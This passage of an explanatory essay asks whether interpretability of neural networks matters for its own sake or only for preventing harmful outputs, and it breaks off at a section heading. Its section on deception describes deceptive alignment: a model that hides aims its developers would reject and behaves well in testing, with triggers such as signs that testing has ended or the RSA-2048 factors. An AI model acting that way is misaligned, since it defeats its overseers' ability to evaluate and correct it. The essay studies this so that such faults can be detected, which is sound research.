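# Is interpretability valuable in itself, or only for making AI systems behave better?

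## What the question asks

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's size, training data and training procedure, but they don't write the steps by which it labels a photograph or answers a question. Those steps form during training, and researchers have to work them out afterwards. Researchers disagree about why this work is worth doing. Some value it only as a way to make AI systems less harmful, while others think it would be worth knowing how a network works even if the knowledge never changed any outputs.

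### Networks and their internals

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, into output numbers. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, adds the results, perhaps with a constant, and applies a simple rule such as replacing any negative total with zero.

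Two such units are enough to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), the function of two bits $a$ and $b$ that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first unit computes $\max(0, a+b)$, the second computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, and the output is the first minus twice the second. When both bits are 1, the units hold 2 and 1, and the output is 0. When only one bit is 1, they hold 1 and 0, and the output is 1.

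The fixed factors and constants are the network's weights. The values its units hold on a given input (2 and 1 when the input is two ones) are its activations. Weights and activations together make up the network's internals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares them to two kinds of belief. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. On his account, a network would hold a standing belief of that sort in its weights, and a judgment active at this moment would be in its activations.

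A large language model has the same ingredients in far greater numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software may also pass the result to a search engine or a program that executes code. A system's behaviour is the outputs it gives for each input, including actions it takes through such tools. Its mechanism is the internal computation that turns an input into an output.

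Most current language models are transformers, a design in which every token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

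The attention term (Attn) mostly moves information between tokens, and the MLP term, an ordinary block of units like the ones above, mostly transforms information within each token's position. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final state equals the starting state plus the sum of the layers' contributions, which a researcher can examine one by one.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can inspect every multiplication it performs, and can repeat or alter any of them exactly. But they still lack an account of the network at a more useful level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the task a machine carries out, the algorithm it uses and the physical process that runs the algorithm. People know nearly everything about the physical process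 in neural networks but rather little about the algorithm.

### Same answer, different steps

Two sorting programs show how behaviour and mechanism can come apart. Give both the list 4, 1, 3, 2.

The first program uses bubble sort. It goes through the list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair that is out of order, and repeats until a whole pass needs no swaps. The first pass turns the list into 1, 3, 2, 4. The second gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and the third makes no swaps.

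The second program uses merge sort. It splits the list into single numbers and joins them into ordered pairs, (1, 4) and (2, 3). Then it joins the pairs by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. It also returns 1, 2, 3, 4.

The programs return the same output for this list and every other list of numbers, so they are functionally equivalent. (Merge sort is faster on long lists, but running time is not part of the output.) Someone who can only type in lists and read the answers will never tell the programs apart, but someone who can pause them can do so immediately and can also change their intermediate results. If that person rearranges the first program's list after its first pass, the later passes still sort it. If they change the second program's pair 2, 3 to 3, 2 before the final join, it returns 1, 3, 2, 4.

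Networks can differ in the same way. Adding the outputs of two new units, $\max(0, a-b)$ and $\max(0, b-a)$, also gives XOR on all four possible inputs. But when both bits are 1, these units output 0 and 0, while the earlier pair output 2 and 1.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides a larger case. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva hand-coded transformers to follow six procedures and generated 100 variants of each. Four of the procedures sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. All 600 models scored at least 96%, so accuracy alone would hardly separate them, though this falls a little short of functional equivalence because models with a few errors can err on different lists. Their activations did separate the sorting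 models from the counting models. Sun and Toneva measured how hard it is to tell two groups of models apart by their activations, on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures.

Sun and Toneva designed those differences, but similar ones also arise in training without anyone planning them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as hours do, learned one algorithm (the "Clock"), while others learned a different one (the "Pizza") or something more complicated. Language models show a similar split on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this skill to different components in two families of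 models, GPT-2 and Pythia. When Sun and Toneva compared activations, the two families scored 0.13 against each other, while models within the same family scored 0.73 in one case and 0.92 in the other.

Examining a network's internals does not guarantee a single description of its mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained a small network on XOR and tried to match two candidate algorithms to its activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So what counts as a network's mechanism may depend partly on a researcher's standards for a good match.

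### Studying from outside and from inside

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Examples are benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. A white-box method uses the model's internals. Researchers also speak of behavioural and mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of pairs $(x, f(x))$ for inputs $x$ drawn from a finite test set. The word "finite" matters because a language model has more possible inputs than anyone could try.

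White-box methods do not always help people understand a model. An alarm that goes off when activations match a certain pattern is a white-box method even if nobody knows what the pattern means. Explanation is more demanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful when its intermediate steps match the network's own. Bubble sort would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of a merge sort program, but it would be wrong about the steps the program takes. White-box methods also need the model's weights, which the companies behind many of the most capable models keep private.

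Six techniques come up again and again in the debate.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influence an output. For an image classifier, researchers commonly calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, and shade the picture accordingly. The map doesn't show how the network uses those parts of the input.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

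Steering means adding a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to a network's activations while it runs, to push its outputs in a chosen direction.

Single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one recognisable concept.

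A circuit is a set of components inside a network, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing "Mary" in the sentence about the drink. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling or altering parts of it and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

The last technique is to read a model's written reasoning. Many language models produce this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. The chain of thought is output, so reading it is a black-box method, and its steps may not match the computation that produced them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count such reading as an explanation of the whole system, including its software and prompts, rather than of the network inside it.

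### Three questions in one

People who argue about the worth of interpretability are often arguing about different things.

One question is whether mechanism matters in itself. Two networks could give the same output on every possible input and differ only inside. If no one could have a good reason to prefer one of them, or to want to know which is in use, then interpretability is valuable only as a means to better behaviour. Otherwise, it has some value that would remain even if it made no difference to behaviour. Experiments alone cannot settle this, because it is partly a question about what people owe one another and what is worth knowing.

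Whether internals are good evidence about behaviour is a separate, largely empirical question. Two real networks may agree on every test and still behave differently later, because one has learned a shortcut that happens to work on the test set. They differ on inputs the testers have not tried, so they are not functionally equivalent. Looking inside might or might not reveal the shortcut sooner than further testing would.

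Another question is how to judge interpretability research, which affects what journals publish and funders support. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging it by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. When the aim is to change a model's outputs, they want researchers to compare their methods with plain alternatives such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. Research can meet this practical standard without making a system behave better. One of their examples is work that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters without changing how the program played.

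Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who cares only about a system's outputs may still think its internals give the best available warning of bad ones. Someone else may believe that a rejected loan applicant deserves to know the real reasons for the decision, but that today's probes are too crude to reveal them. If a white-box method does worse than ordinary testing in an experiment, that is evidence about how useful the method is, but not about whether the applicant deserves an explanation.

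### The main positions

On one view, how a network works matters only because it predicts harmful outputs on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those in training and testing. If someone could check every input in advance, interpretability would add nothing, on this view. People who hold it can still be very enthusiastic about the research, as long as they expect it to catch failures that tests miss.

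Others hold that a system's mechanism also matters for reasons that would remain even if its outputs stayed the same. Some of these reasons concern the people a system judges. Chalmers, for example, mentions why an AI system makes its decisions and what biases enter into them. Another reason is knowledge, since a network may have found a method or a regularity that no human knows. There are also reasons that concern the system itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are, or may one day be, sentient and deserving of rights. A person can accept any one of these reasons without accepting the others.

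A third position is that researchers should pursue understanding for its own sake, because nobody can foresee its uses. Orgad and colleagues attribute a version of this view to the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* asked readers to imagine listing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of number theory, which people thought irrelevant until modern encryption came to depend on it. These arguments still justify research by its usefulness, even though nobody can name the uses in advance. Scientific curiosity, which Barez and colleagues list as a motive in its own right, does not depend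 on the research proving useful.

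## The argument that concern about mechanism is concern about harmful outputs on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose an image classifier labels every husky in its test set correctly, but only because it detects snow in the background. Peter Hase, an interpretability researcher, mentions a similar example in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. Most people who learn about the snow will want to fix the classifier. If asked why, they will probably say that it will miss a husky on a lawn or mistake another dog in the snow for a husky. Their reason for objecting to how the classifier works is therefore that it will mislabel kinds of photographs the test set lacked.

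The out-of-distribution argument generalises from cases like this one to the claim that all concern about mechanism is ultimately concern about harmful outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

### The argument in steps

It starts from the claim that an AI system does harm only through its outputs. A chatbot harms someone by giving bad medical advice, and an agent with access to a company's files might harm the company by deleting them. Write $f(x)$ for the system's output on input $x$, $h(x, f(x))$ for the amount of harm that output does, and $p(x)$ for the probability that a given use of the system presents input $x$. The expected harm per use is then

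$$H(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x, f(x)).$$

Weights and activations affect this sum only by determining $f$, so two functionally equivalent networks have the same expected harm.

The next step concerns what testers already know. If $T$ is the set of inputs they have tried, the sum splits into two parts:

$$H(f) = \sum_{x \in T} p(x)\,h(x, f(x)) \;+\; \sum_{x \notin T} p(x)\,h(x, f(x)).$$

Testers have seen every output the network gave on the inputs they tried. If one of those outputs is harmful, they can object to it directly. If none is, learning how the network produced them won't make any of them harmful. So testers can only use knowledge of the mechanism to learn something new about outputs on inputs they haven't tried.

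Most untested inputs are not very worrying either. If a bank tests its loan program on 10,000 applications chosen at random from those it receives, the error rate in the sample will be close to the rate on other applications of the same kind. Sampling works badly for rare inputs and for kinds of input missing from the sample. By elimination, concern about mechanism must be about these inputs.

The formula makes the moral assumption that harm depends only on the input and the output. Someone who thinks a biased procedure can wrong a person even when it reaches the right answer would write $h(x, f(x), m)$, where $m$ is the mechanism, so two functionally equivalent networks could differ in expected harm. People who care about mechanism because of explanation, scientific knowledge or the moral status of the system would also want $m$ somewhere in the calculation. Algebra can't settle which formula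 is right, but it does show that rejecting the argument means denying that only the input and output matter.

The step about testers is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that people recognise a harmful output when they see one. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan names two problems he considers the really difficult ones in AI safety. A model may do something catastrophic on a future input that is hard to find, or it may give an answer that looks good but isn't. The second problem can arise even on an ordinary request, for example when a model writes a program with a subtle security hole and the testers who review it miss the hole.

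Gross, who works on mechanistic interpretability and software verification, thinks understanding would help here too. If people know what makes an output look good, they can better understand the gap between looking good and being good. A defender of the argument should therefore widen it from harmful outputs on unfamiliar inputs to harmful outputs that nobody has noticed. In the wider version, outputs are still the only thing that matters.

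### What a clean test record leaves open

Rare faults can do a lot of damage when a system has many users. Suppose a fault appears once in every million inputs, and testers draw their inputs from the same mix as users do. The chance that 10,000 tests include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995,$$

or about 1%. Over a billion uses, the same fault causes about $10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000$ failures. The testers would need roughly 693,000 tests for an even chance of seeing it once, and about 3 million for a 95% chance.

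If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. A system with a rate just below that would fail nearly 300,000 times in a billion uses.

Severity matters as well as frequency. Filan suggested to Gross that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for someone who fears a small chance of a terrible event. Suppose an ordinary error happens in 1% of uses and does one unit of harm, while a rare fault happens in one use in a million and does 100,000 units. Over a billion uses, the ordinary errors do 10 million units of harm and the rare faults do 100 million, although the ordinary errors are 10,000 times as common. Amodei similarly says that AI is not used in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because a small number of mistakes could be very harmful. He hopes interpretability will help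 people bound the range of possible errors.

Only very small systems can be tested on every input. Gross studied a tiny transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, and a computer can check it on all its inputs in about a minute. But each extra token multiplies the number of possible inputs by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts.

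These figures also overstate how reliable testing is, because they hold only if tests and real use involve the same mix of inputs. An attacker who has planted a Trojan knows the trigger and will send it on purpose. If the testers' way of choosing inputs can never produce the trigger, running more tests of the same sort won't find it. Hase points out that developers also can't fully reproduce some settings in a test, such as some of a model's interactions with real people.

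Great skill on ordinary inputs offers little protection against failure on unfamiliar ones. In an earlier AXRP episode, with the MIT researcher Stephen Casper, Filan described how researchers trained a program to beat the strongest Go-playing systems. The program was not good at Go in general, and Filan thought a beginner could defeat it after a day or two of lessons. Yet it beat its far stronger targets, using a strategy that a decent human player could copy. This fits the idea that the danger lies in unfamiliar inputs. But the researchers found the weakness by training an opponent and did not need to work out the target's algorithm first, so studying internals is not the only way to look for such failures.

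### Deception as a rare trigger

AI safety researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a system that has aims its developers would reject, but behaves well in training and testing so that they won't change it. This definition seems to concern what goes on inside the system, but Casper described the problem to AXRP in 2023 without referring to aims or pretence. He said a deceptively aligned model has triggers for bad behaviour that, by assumption, nobody will come across in normal training or evaluation, which makes it quite similar to a model with a Trojan. In both cases, he said, one way to describe the problem is that developers need to characterise what a model will do on unseen, anomalous data.

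On this account, a developer can worry about deception without having an opinion on whether models have intentions. The account also fits Casper's general view that interpretability is for finding bugs and guiding their repair. He puts less emphasis on basic discoveries about networks, partly because highly capable systems may arrive soon and partly because practical tasks show more clearly whether the field is making progress. He doesn't deny that such discoveries are useful.

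The comparison with Trojans can mislead because a typical Trojan has a fixed trigger, such as an odd phrase or a patch in the corner of an image, while a deceptive system might respond to any sign that testing is over. Once the system is in use, nearly every input might contain such a sign. In that case, the calculation with a one-in-a-million fault would badly understate the danger. The out-of-distribution argument still covers this case, because those inputs would be unlike the ones in training and testing.

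In a thought experiment about an extremely rare trigger, a system behaves impeccably until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that the security company RSA published as a factoring challenge. Nobody has publicly announced these factors. The system can easily recognise them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but testers have no practical way to produce them. If each prime is 1,024 binary digits long, there are about $10^{305}$ candidates, and even known methods faster than guessing would take far too long on existing computers. The factors' appearance would also be good evidence that someone now has much better computers or mathematics than the testers had, so the testers can't create that situation in a test.

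Someone who can inspect and alter the network's internals doesn't need the factors. If they find where the network compares a product with RSA-2048, they can set the result to "equal" by hand and watch what the system does. Casper singled out mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's activations during training instead of its inputs, as uniquely equipped for problems like deceptive alignment. This is perhaps because both can bypass the search for an input, as in the RSA example. But that example is idealised. In a real network, the comparison might not sit in one recognisable place, and researchers could easily overlook it among billions of weights.

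### Two networks with the same outputs

Comparing functionally equivalent networks is a good way to test the argument. Suppose a hospital must choose between two networks that give the same output on every possible scan. If the out-of-distribution argument is right, any difference in their mechanisms gives the hospital no reason to prefer one over the other.

Many people will hesitate at this, probably partly because they don't quite believe that the two networks agree on every input. They may imagine that one network relies on a stamp in the corner of the scan, and expect it to fail when the stamp is missing. But a scan without the stamp is also an input, so if one network changed its answer there, a functionally equivalent network would change its answer in the same way. In practice nobody has a guarantee that two networks agree on every input, so people are right to be suspicious of an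 odd mechanism. But their suspicion isn't evidence that mechanism matters when the guarantee holds.

Gross told AXRP that the word "max" completely describes a network that always picks the largest number, if one only wants to describe inputs and outputs. Filan raised the question of why anyone should want more in his conversation with Hase. They were discussing whether a language model's beliefs have to aim at truth, or whether a belief is anything that combines with something like a desire to produce behaviour. Filan was drawn to the second, simpler view as a way of understanding what models do and why. "As long as I can use it, why do I care?" he asked. Hase replied that a system's behaviour in different situations is easier to predict if its beliefs track the truth and stay separate from its desires. He was defending a claim about what beliefs are by appealing to prediction, as the out-of-distribution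 argument would lead one to expect, although he also acknowledges an intuitive draw to knowing how these systems work.

Internal differences can sound important and still have no effect on any output. Filan mentioned a mathematical result, known as Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, that lets someone change an agent's probabilities and values together while its actions stay the same. Umbrellas provide a simpler case of the same kind. Ann thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella costs her 1 unit in any weather, and getting caught without one costs 4. Her expected cost is 1 with the umbrella and $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ without it, so she takes it. Bob thinks the chance of rain is only 25%, but getting caught costs him 8. Carrying the umbrella costs him 2 on a wet day and 2/3 on a dry one. His expected costs are

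$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1 \quad\text{with it, and}\quad 0.25 \times 8 = 2 \quad\text{without it.}$$

So Bob makes the same choice as Ann. They will still choose alike after hearing a forecast if both update their probabilities by Bayes' rule and agree on how reliable the forecast is. Nobody could tell from a record of their umbrella choices, however long, which of them thinks rain is more likely, and someone who cares only about those choices has no reason to find out.

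The argument is weaker when outputs describe the mechanism. Suppose that the bubble sort program and the merge sort program both print "sorted by merge sort" under every list. They are still functionally equivalent, but the statement is true only of the merge sort program. Hase told AXRP that language models also generate plausible explanations of their decisions that don't match how they reached those decisions. If a false statement is a harm in itself, then the harm of such outputs depends on the mechanism, even for someone who looks only at outputs.

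A defender could reply that the falsehood does no harm unless somebody relies on it, and that anyone who used it to predict the sorted lists would predict them correctly. This is a good reply for sorting, but it is less convincing when a person has asked for a true account of a decision about them.

### Differences that appear after training or editing

Developers usually train a network further, compress it or adjust particular outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input can give different outputs after developers make the same change to both.

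Two very small networks are enough to show this. Each multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so $f(x) = abx$. In network A, both weights are 1. In network B, $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 0.1. Both networks return $x$ for every $x$. Now train each of them for one step on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. With the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 2)^2$ and a step size of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent makes the updates

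$$a \leftarrow a + 0.01\,b\,(2 - ab), \qquad b \leftarrow b + 0.01\,a\,(2 - ab).$$

The training step changes both of A's weights to 1.01, so A now multiplies its input by 1.0201, which is barely different from before. The same step changes B's weights to 10.001 and 0.2, so B now multiplies its input by 2.0002, which is almost exactly the target.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined a richer case, networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same images. Each hidden unit also has a value at every point, so they could display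 what it computes as a picture.

The outputs matched, but the internals looked very different. In the evolved networks, many units corresponded to sensible parts or regularities of the image. The trained networks produced the same image with disorganized internals, which the researchers call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network computes what should be one thing in several disconnected places, and "entangled" means that it mixes together things that should be independent. Varying a single weight in an evolved network that draws a skull opened and closed the mouth, while similar changes to its trained counterpart tended to distort the picture in less meaningful ways.

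Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may also have fractured entangled representations, and that these may hold back generalisation, creativity and further learning. Results from networks that each draw a single picture can't establish this about language models, but they are good evidence that networks with matching outputs can have internals that respond very differently to change.

It is unclear whether this kind of difference counts as a difference in behaviour. Networks A and B behaved identically before training, by the definition used so far, but a developer about to train one of them had good reason to care which one it was. The out-of-distribution argument, taken literally, is therefore false. Its defenders can reply that the developer cares about the retrained network's outputs, and that these should also count as behaviour.

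This argument needs a limit on what counts as behaviour. Suppose behaviour includes whatever a network would do after any change to its internals. Then the two sorting programs' different responses to a swap halfway through would count as a difference in behaviour, and so would every other difference in mechanism that an experimenter could expose by tampering. The claim that mechanism matters only through behaviour would be trivially true, and even people who value mechanism for its own sake could agree with it.

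A reasonable compromise is to count only the changes that people are likely to make. Let $q(e)$ be the probability of a change $e$, with "no change" as one of the options, and let $f_e$ be the function that the network computes afterwards. Expected harm is then

$$H = \sum_e q(e) \sum_x p(x)\,h(x, f_e(x)).$$

This sum includes a customer training the model on company documents, but not an imaginary experimenter swapping numbers at random. The claim that only this sum matters is not trivial. It could still be wrong, since someone might care about a mechanism that no likely change would expose. It is easier to defend than the original claim because it covers unfamiliar versions of a network as well as unfamiliar inputs. But it doesn't give mechanism any independent value, since the developer who prefers network B to network A does so for the sake of later outputs.

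### Internals as evidence

The out-of-distribution argument is about why mechanism matters, and it leaves open how to investigate it. Similarly, engineers care about hairline cracks in a steel bridge only because the bridge might fall, but they still X-ray the steel because loading the bridge until something breaks is a poor way to find cracks.

Hase thinks the strongest case for interpretability starts from what tests can't show. A multiple-choice exam may show that a model gives the right answers about biological weapons, or about what other people are thinking, but not whether the reasoning behind those answers would carry over to situations outside the exam. If researchers could inspect the reasoning and found it sound, they would have grounds to expect good answers elsewhere. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey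 argues that claims about a model's weights may be more robust than claims based on its activations, because the weights do the generalising.

There is some evidence that features hidden from people matter in this way. Casper cited *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper about how changes to images that people can barely see can fool classifiers. The researchers altered images so that a classifier would mistake them for another class, then labelled them with that wrong class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on these images still learned to classify ordinary, unaltered images reasonably well. So the faint patterns carried real information, and a classifier can rely on them, pass its tests and then fail when someone tampers with the patterns.

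How much an inspection is worth depends on its reliability. Suppose developers think there is a 1% chance that their model contains a one-in-a-million fault, and the model then passes 10,000 tests. A faulty model would pass them 99% of the time, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a fault only from 1% to 0.99%. Now suppose they also have a white-box detector that catches 80% of such faults and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If the detector finds nothing, the probability (setting the tests aside) becomes

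$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.2\%.$$

If the detector raises an alarm, the probability increases to about 14%. Even a mediocre detector would give the developers far more information than all those tests. But the 80% and 5% figures are invented, and only experiments on planted Trojans and other known faults can provide real ones.

Earlier results are a reason to be cautious in predicting those figures. Hase told AXRP that saliency maps, which once seemed to expose errors like the one with the husky and the snow, mostly turned out not to be useful in studies with people. Theoretical work has shown that some popular methods of this type can do no better than chance in certain settings.

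Gross has a more general worry. A full explanation of how a person grows, he said, would have to describe the processes of growth and also establish that nothing in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons kill in minute doses. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time studying behaviour that a network shows, and little ruling out other behaviour. Gross said in 2025 that existing techniques were nowhere close to establishing with certainty that a network will never do some particular thing. Someone who values interpretability for its warnings about rare disasters is therefore relying on it for one of its hardest tasks.

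### Whether anyone can read internals without behaviour

A converse claim is that nobody can interpret a network's internals without studying its behaviour. An old puzzle about computing devices explains its appeal. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, but OR if low voltage stands for 1. Measuring the circuit more carefully won't settle which function it computes. One has to look at what goes into the circuit and what the rest of the machine does with the result.

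Interpretability researchers face a practical version of this problem. To label a feature in a sparse autoencoder, they often collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs share. Hase calls this more an art than a science, because a handful of examples can fit several labels and people favour patterns that make sense to them. Other researchers start with a concept, such as stripes, and look for a matching direction in the network's activations. This requires striped and unstriped pictures, and critics have found that using a different set may change the direction they find.

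Sharkey's own method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It is designed to find simple components, with as few as possible active on any one input. Filan asked him how it would handle a car, since the speedometer and steering wheel both work whenever the car moves and the method might put them in a single component. Sharkey answered that this depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the aim is to get from one place to another and the driver ignores the speed, removing the speedometer changes nothing. The engine and brakes are easier to separate, because the driver isn't braking for much of the journey. He agreed with Filan that researchers can tell mechanisms apart only if they look at a wide enough range of inputs.

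Failures on unfamiliar inputs can be hard to foresee by studying a model's internals, because a component that matters only when a rare trigger appears will do nothing on almost all the data researchers use to label components. It may therefore get no label or a wrong one. Hase notes that an exhaustive search for a feature's strongest activations would mean running the model over its entire training data, which would take an impractical amount of compute, and the trigger may not be in that data.

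The difficulty is serious but not decisive, because interpretation may require researchers to observe some behaviour without requiring them to observe the behaviour they hope to predict. A programmer who has learned how a merge sort program works by watching it sort lists of four numbers can predict what it will do with a list of four thousand. Researchers can also activate an inactive component by hand and see which outputs follow. Sharkey wants them to decompose a network on as broad a range of data as possible before asking what its components mean, so that they might find things they weren't looking for.

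Weights that no observed behaviour explains could also be a warning, though perhaps an unreliable one. Even in the tiny transformer that picks the largest number, Gross found leftover weights that looked more or less random, and most of the work went into proving that they did not harm the network's answers.

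## Reasons to care about mechanism when outputs are the same

People who reject the out-of-distribution argument usually cite discrimination, the explanations institutions owe the people they judge, scientific knowledge, or the moral status of the system.

### Discrimination in hiring

Suppose a warehouse can use either of two programs to screen 100 job applicants, 60 of them white and 40 Black. Program A rejects every Black applicant. Program B rejects everyone who lives more than ten miles away. All 40 Black applicants live more than ten miles away and all 60 white applicants live closer, so the two programs reject the same people.

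American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of their race, from disparate impact. An employer causes disparate impact by using a rule that doesn't mention race but shuts out far more people of one race than another, without a good enough business reason. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them did well. Program A is plainly disparate treatment. The employer might be able to defend Program B, for example if staff have to reach the warehouse quickly in an emergency.

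A disparate-impact case starts from the number of people of each race that a rule rejects, which is the same for A and B. Disparate treatment depends on reasons, but here the difference in reasons also changes the outputs for other people, since the programs agree only about these 100. An auditor can take the form of a Black applicant who lives twelve miles away, change only the race, and run both programs again. Program A now accepts the form and Program B still rejects it. The complaint against A is therefore about outputs, because A gives different answers to people who differ only in race.

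Economists study human employers in a similar way. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented résumés that were randomly assigned typically white or typically Black names. Employers responded to the white names about 50% more often. Someone auditing software can give it the same résumé twice and change only the name. The researchers couldn't do this with an employer, so they needed thousands of résumés.

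It isn't always clear what the result means, though. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that a person's race can't be changed while everything else about their life stays the same. A Black applicant's address and school may reflect her race, so an auditor has to decide whether to change those too, and can't settle that by looking at outputs.

The case is harder when the program is never given anyone's race. Programs C and D receive only the applicant's postcode, one of four in the town. Program C looks up the share of residents there who are Black and rejects the applicant if it is more than half. Program D looks up the travel time from there and rejects the applicant if it is more than 30 minutes.

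| Postcode | Black residents (used by C) | Travel time (used by D) | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 minutes | accept |
| 2 | 20% | 15 minutes | accept |
| 3 | 70% | 40 minutes | reject |
| 4 | 80% | 50 minutes | reject |

C and D give the same output for every input they could ever receive, so they are fully functionally equivalent. An auditor can't tell them apart by changing the race on the form, because the form doesn't ask for it. Most people would still object much more strongly to C.

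A defender of the out-of-distribution argument can reply that people move house. When someone updates the two tables, C and D will reject different applicants, and C's decisions will still follow race. This probably explains much of the objection. To rule out such changes, suppose the warehouse will close next month and nobody will update anything. Whether any objection remains depends on what makes discrimination wrong. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and C and D do the same harm to the same applicants. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that it is wrong when it demeans people. Sorting applicants by the race of their neighbours could demean them in a way that sorting by travel time does not.

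If a manager wrote C's table, the manager's emails may be better evidence than the program. Internals matter more when nobody chose the rule and a network learned it from past hiring decisions. But they would be hard to interpret in this town, where race and travel time are correlated. A probe might well recover race from the activations of a network that uses only travel time. Chalmers also points out that a system might believe that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group without having such refusals as a goal. A probe could miss that distinction too.

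Counterfactual outputs can also fail to show whether race caused a rejection when the program takes race as an input. Programs E and F both reject anyone who is Black or lives more than ten miles away, and both stop as soon as they find a ground for rejection. E checks race first and F checks distance first. They give the same answer on every possible form, including forms on which an auditor has changed the race. If a Black applicant lives twelve miles away, E rejects her because of her race, while F rejects her because of her distance without checking her race. Both programs still reject her if the auditor changes only her race.

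An audit of other forms would show that both programs discriminate, since both turn away Black applicants who live nearby, but it would not show which ground either program used in her case. For human employers, American law treats a racial motive as a wrong in itself, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Since 1991, an employer has broken the law if race was a motivating factor in a decision, even when other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can't award her damages or the job, but it can declare that the employer broke the law, order the employer to stop and make it pay her legal fees. It is unclear whether a court would treat the order of two checks in a program as a motive.

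So an employer, an auditor or a regulator can learn most of what they need to know from counterfactual outputs. In cases like C and D, or E and F, the mechanism still matters, but only to people who think a bad reason can wrong someone who would have lost out anyway.

### Explanations for the person affected

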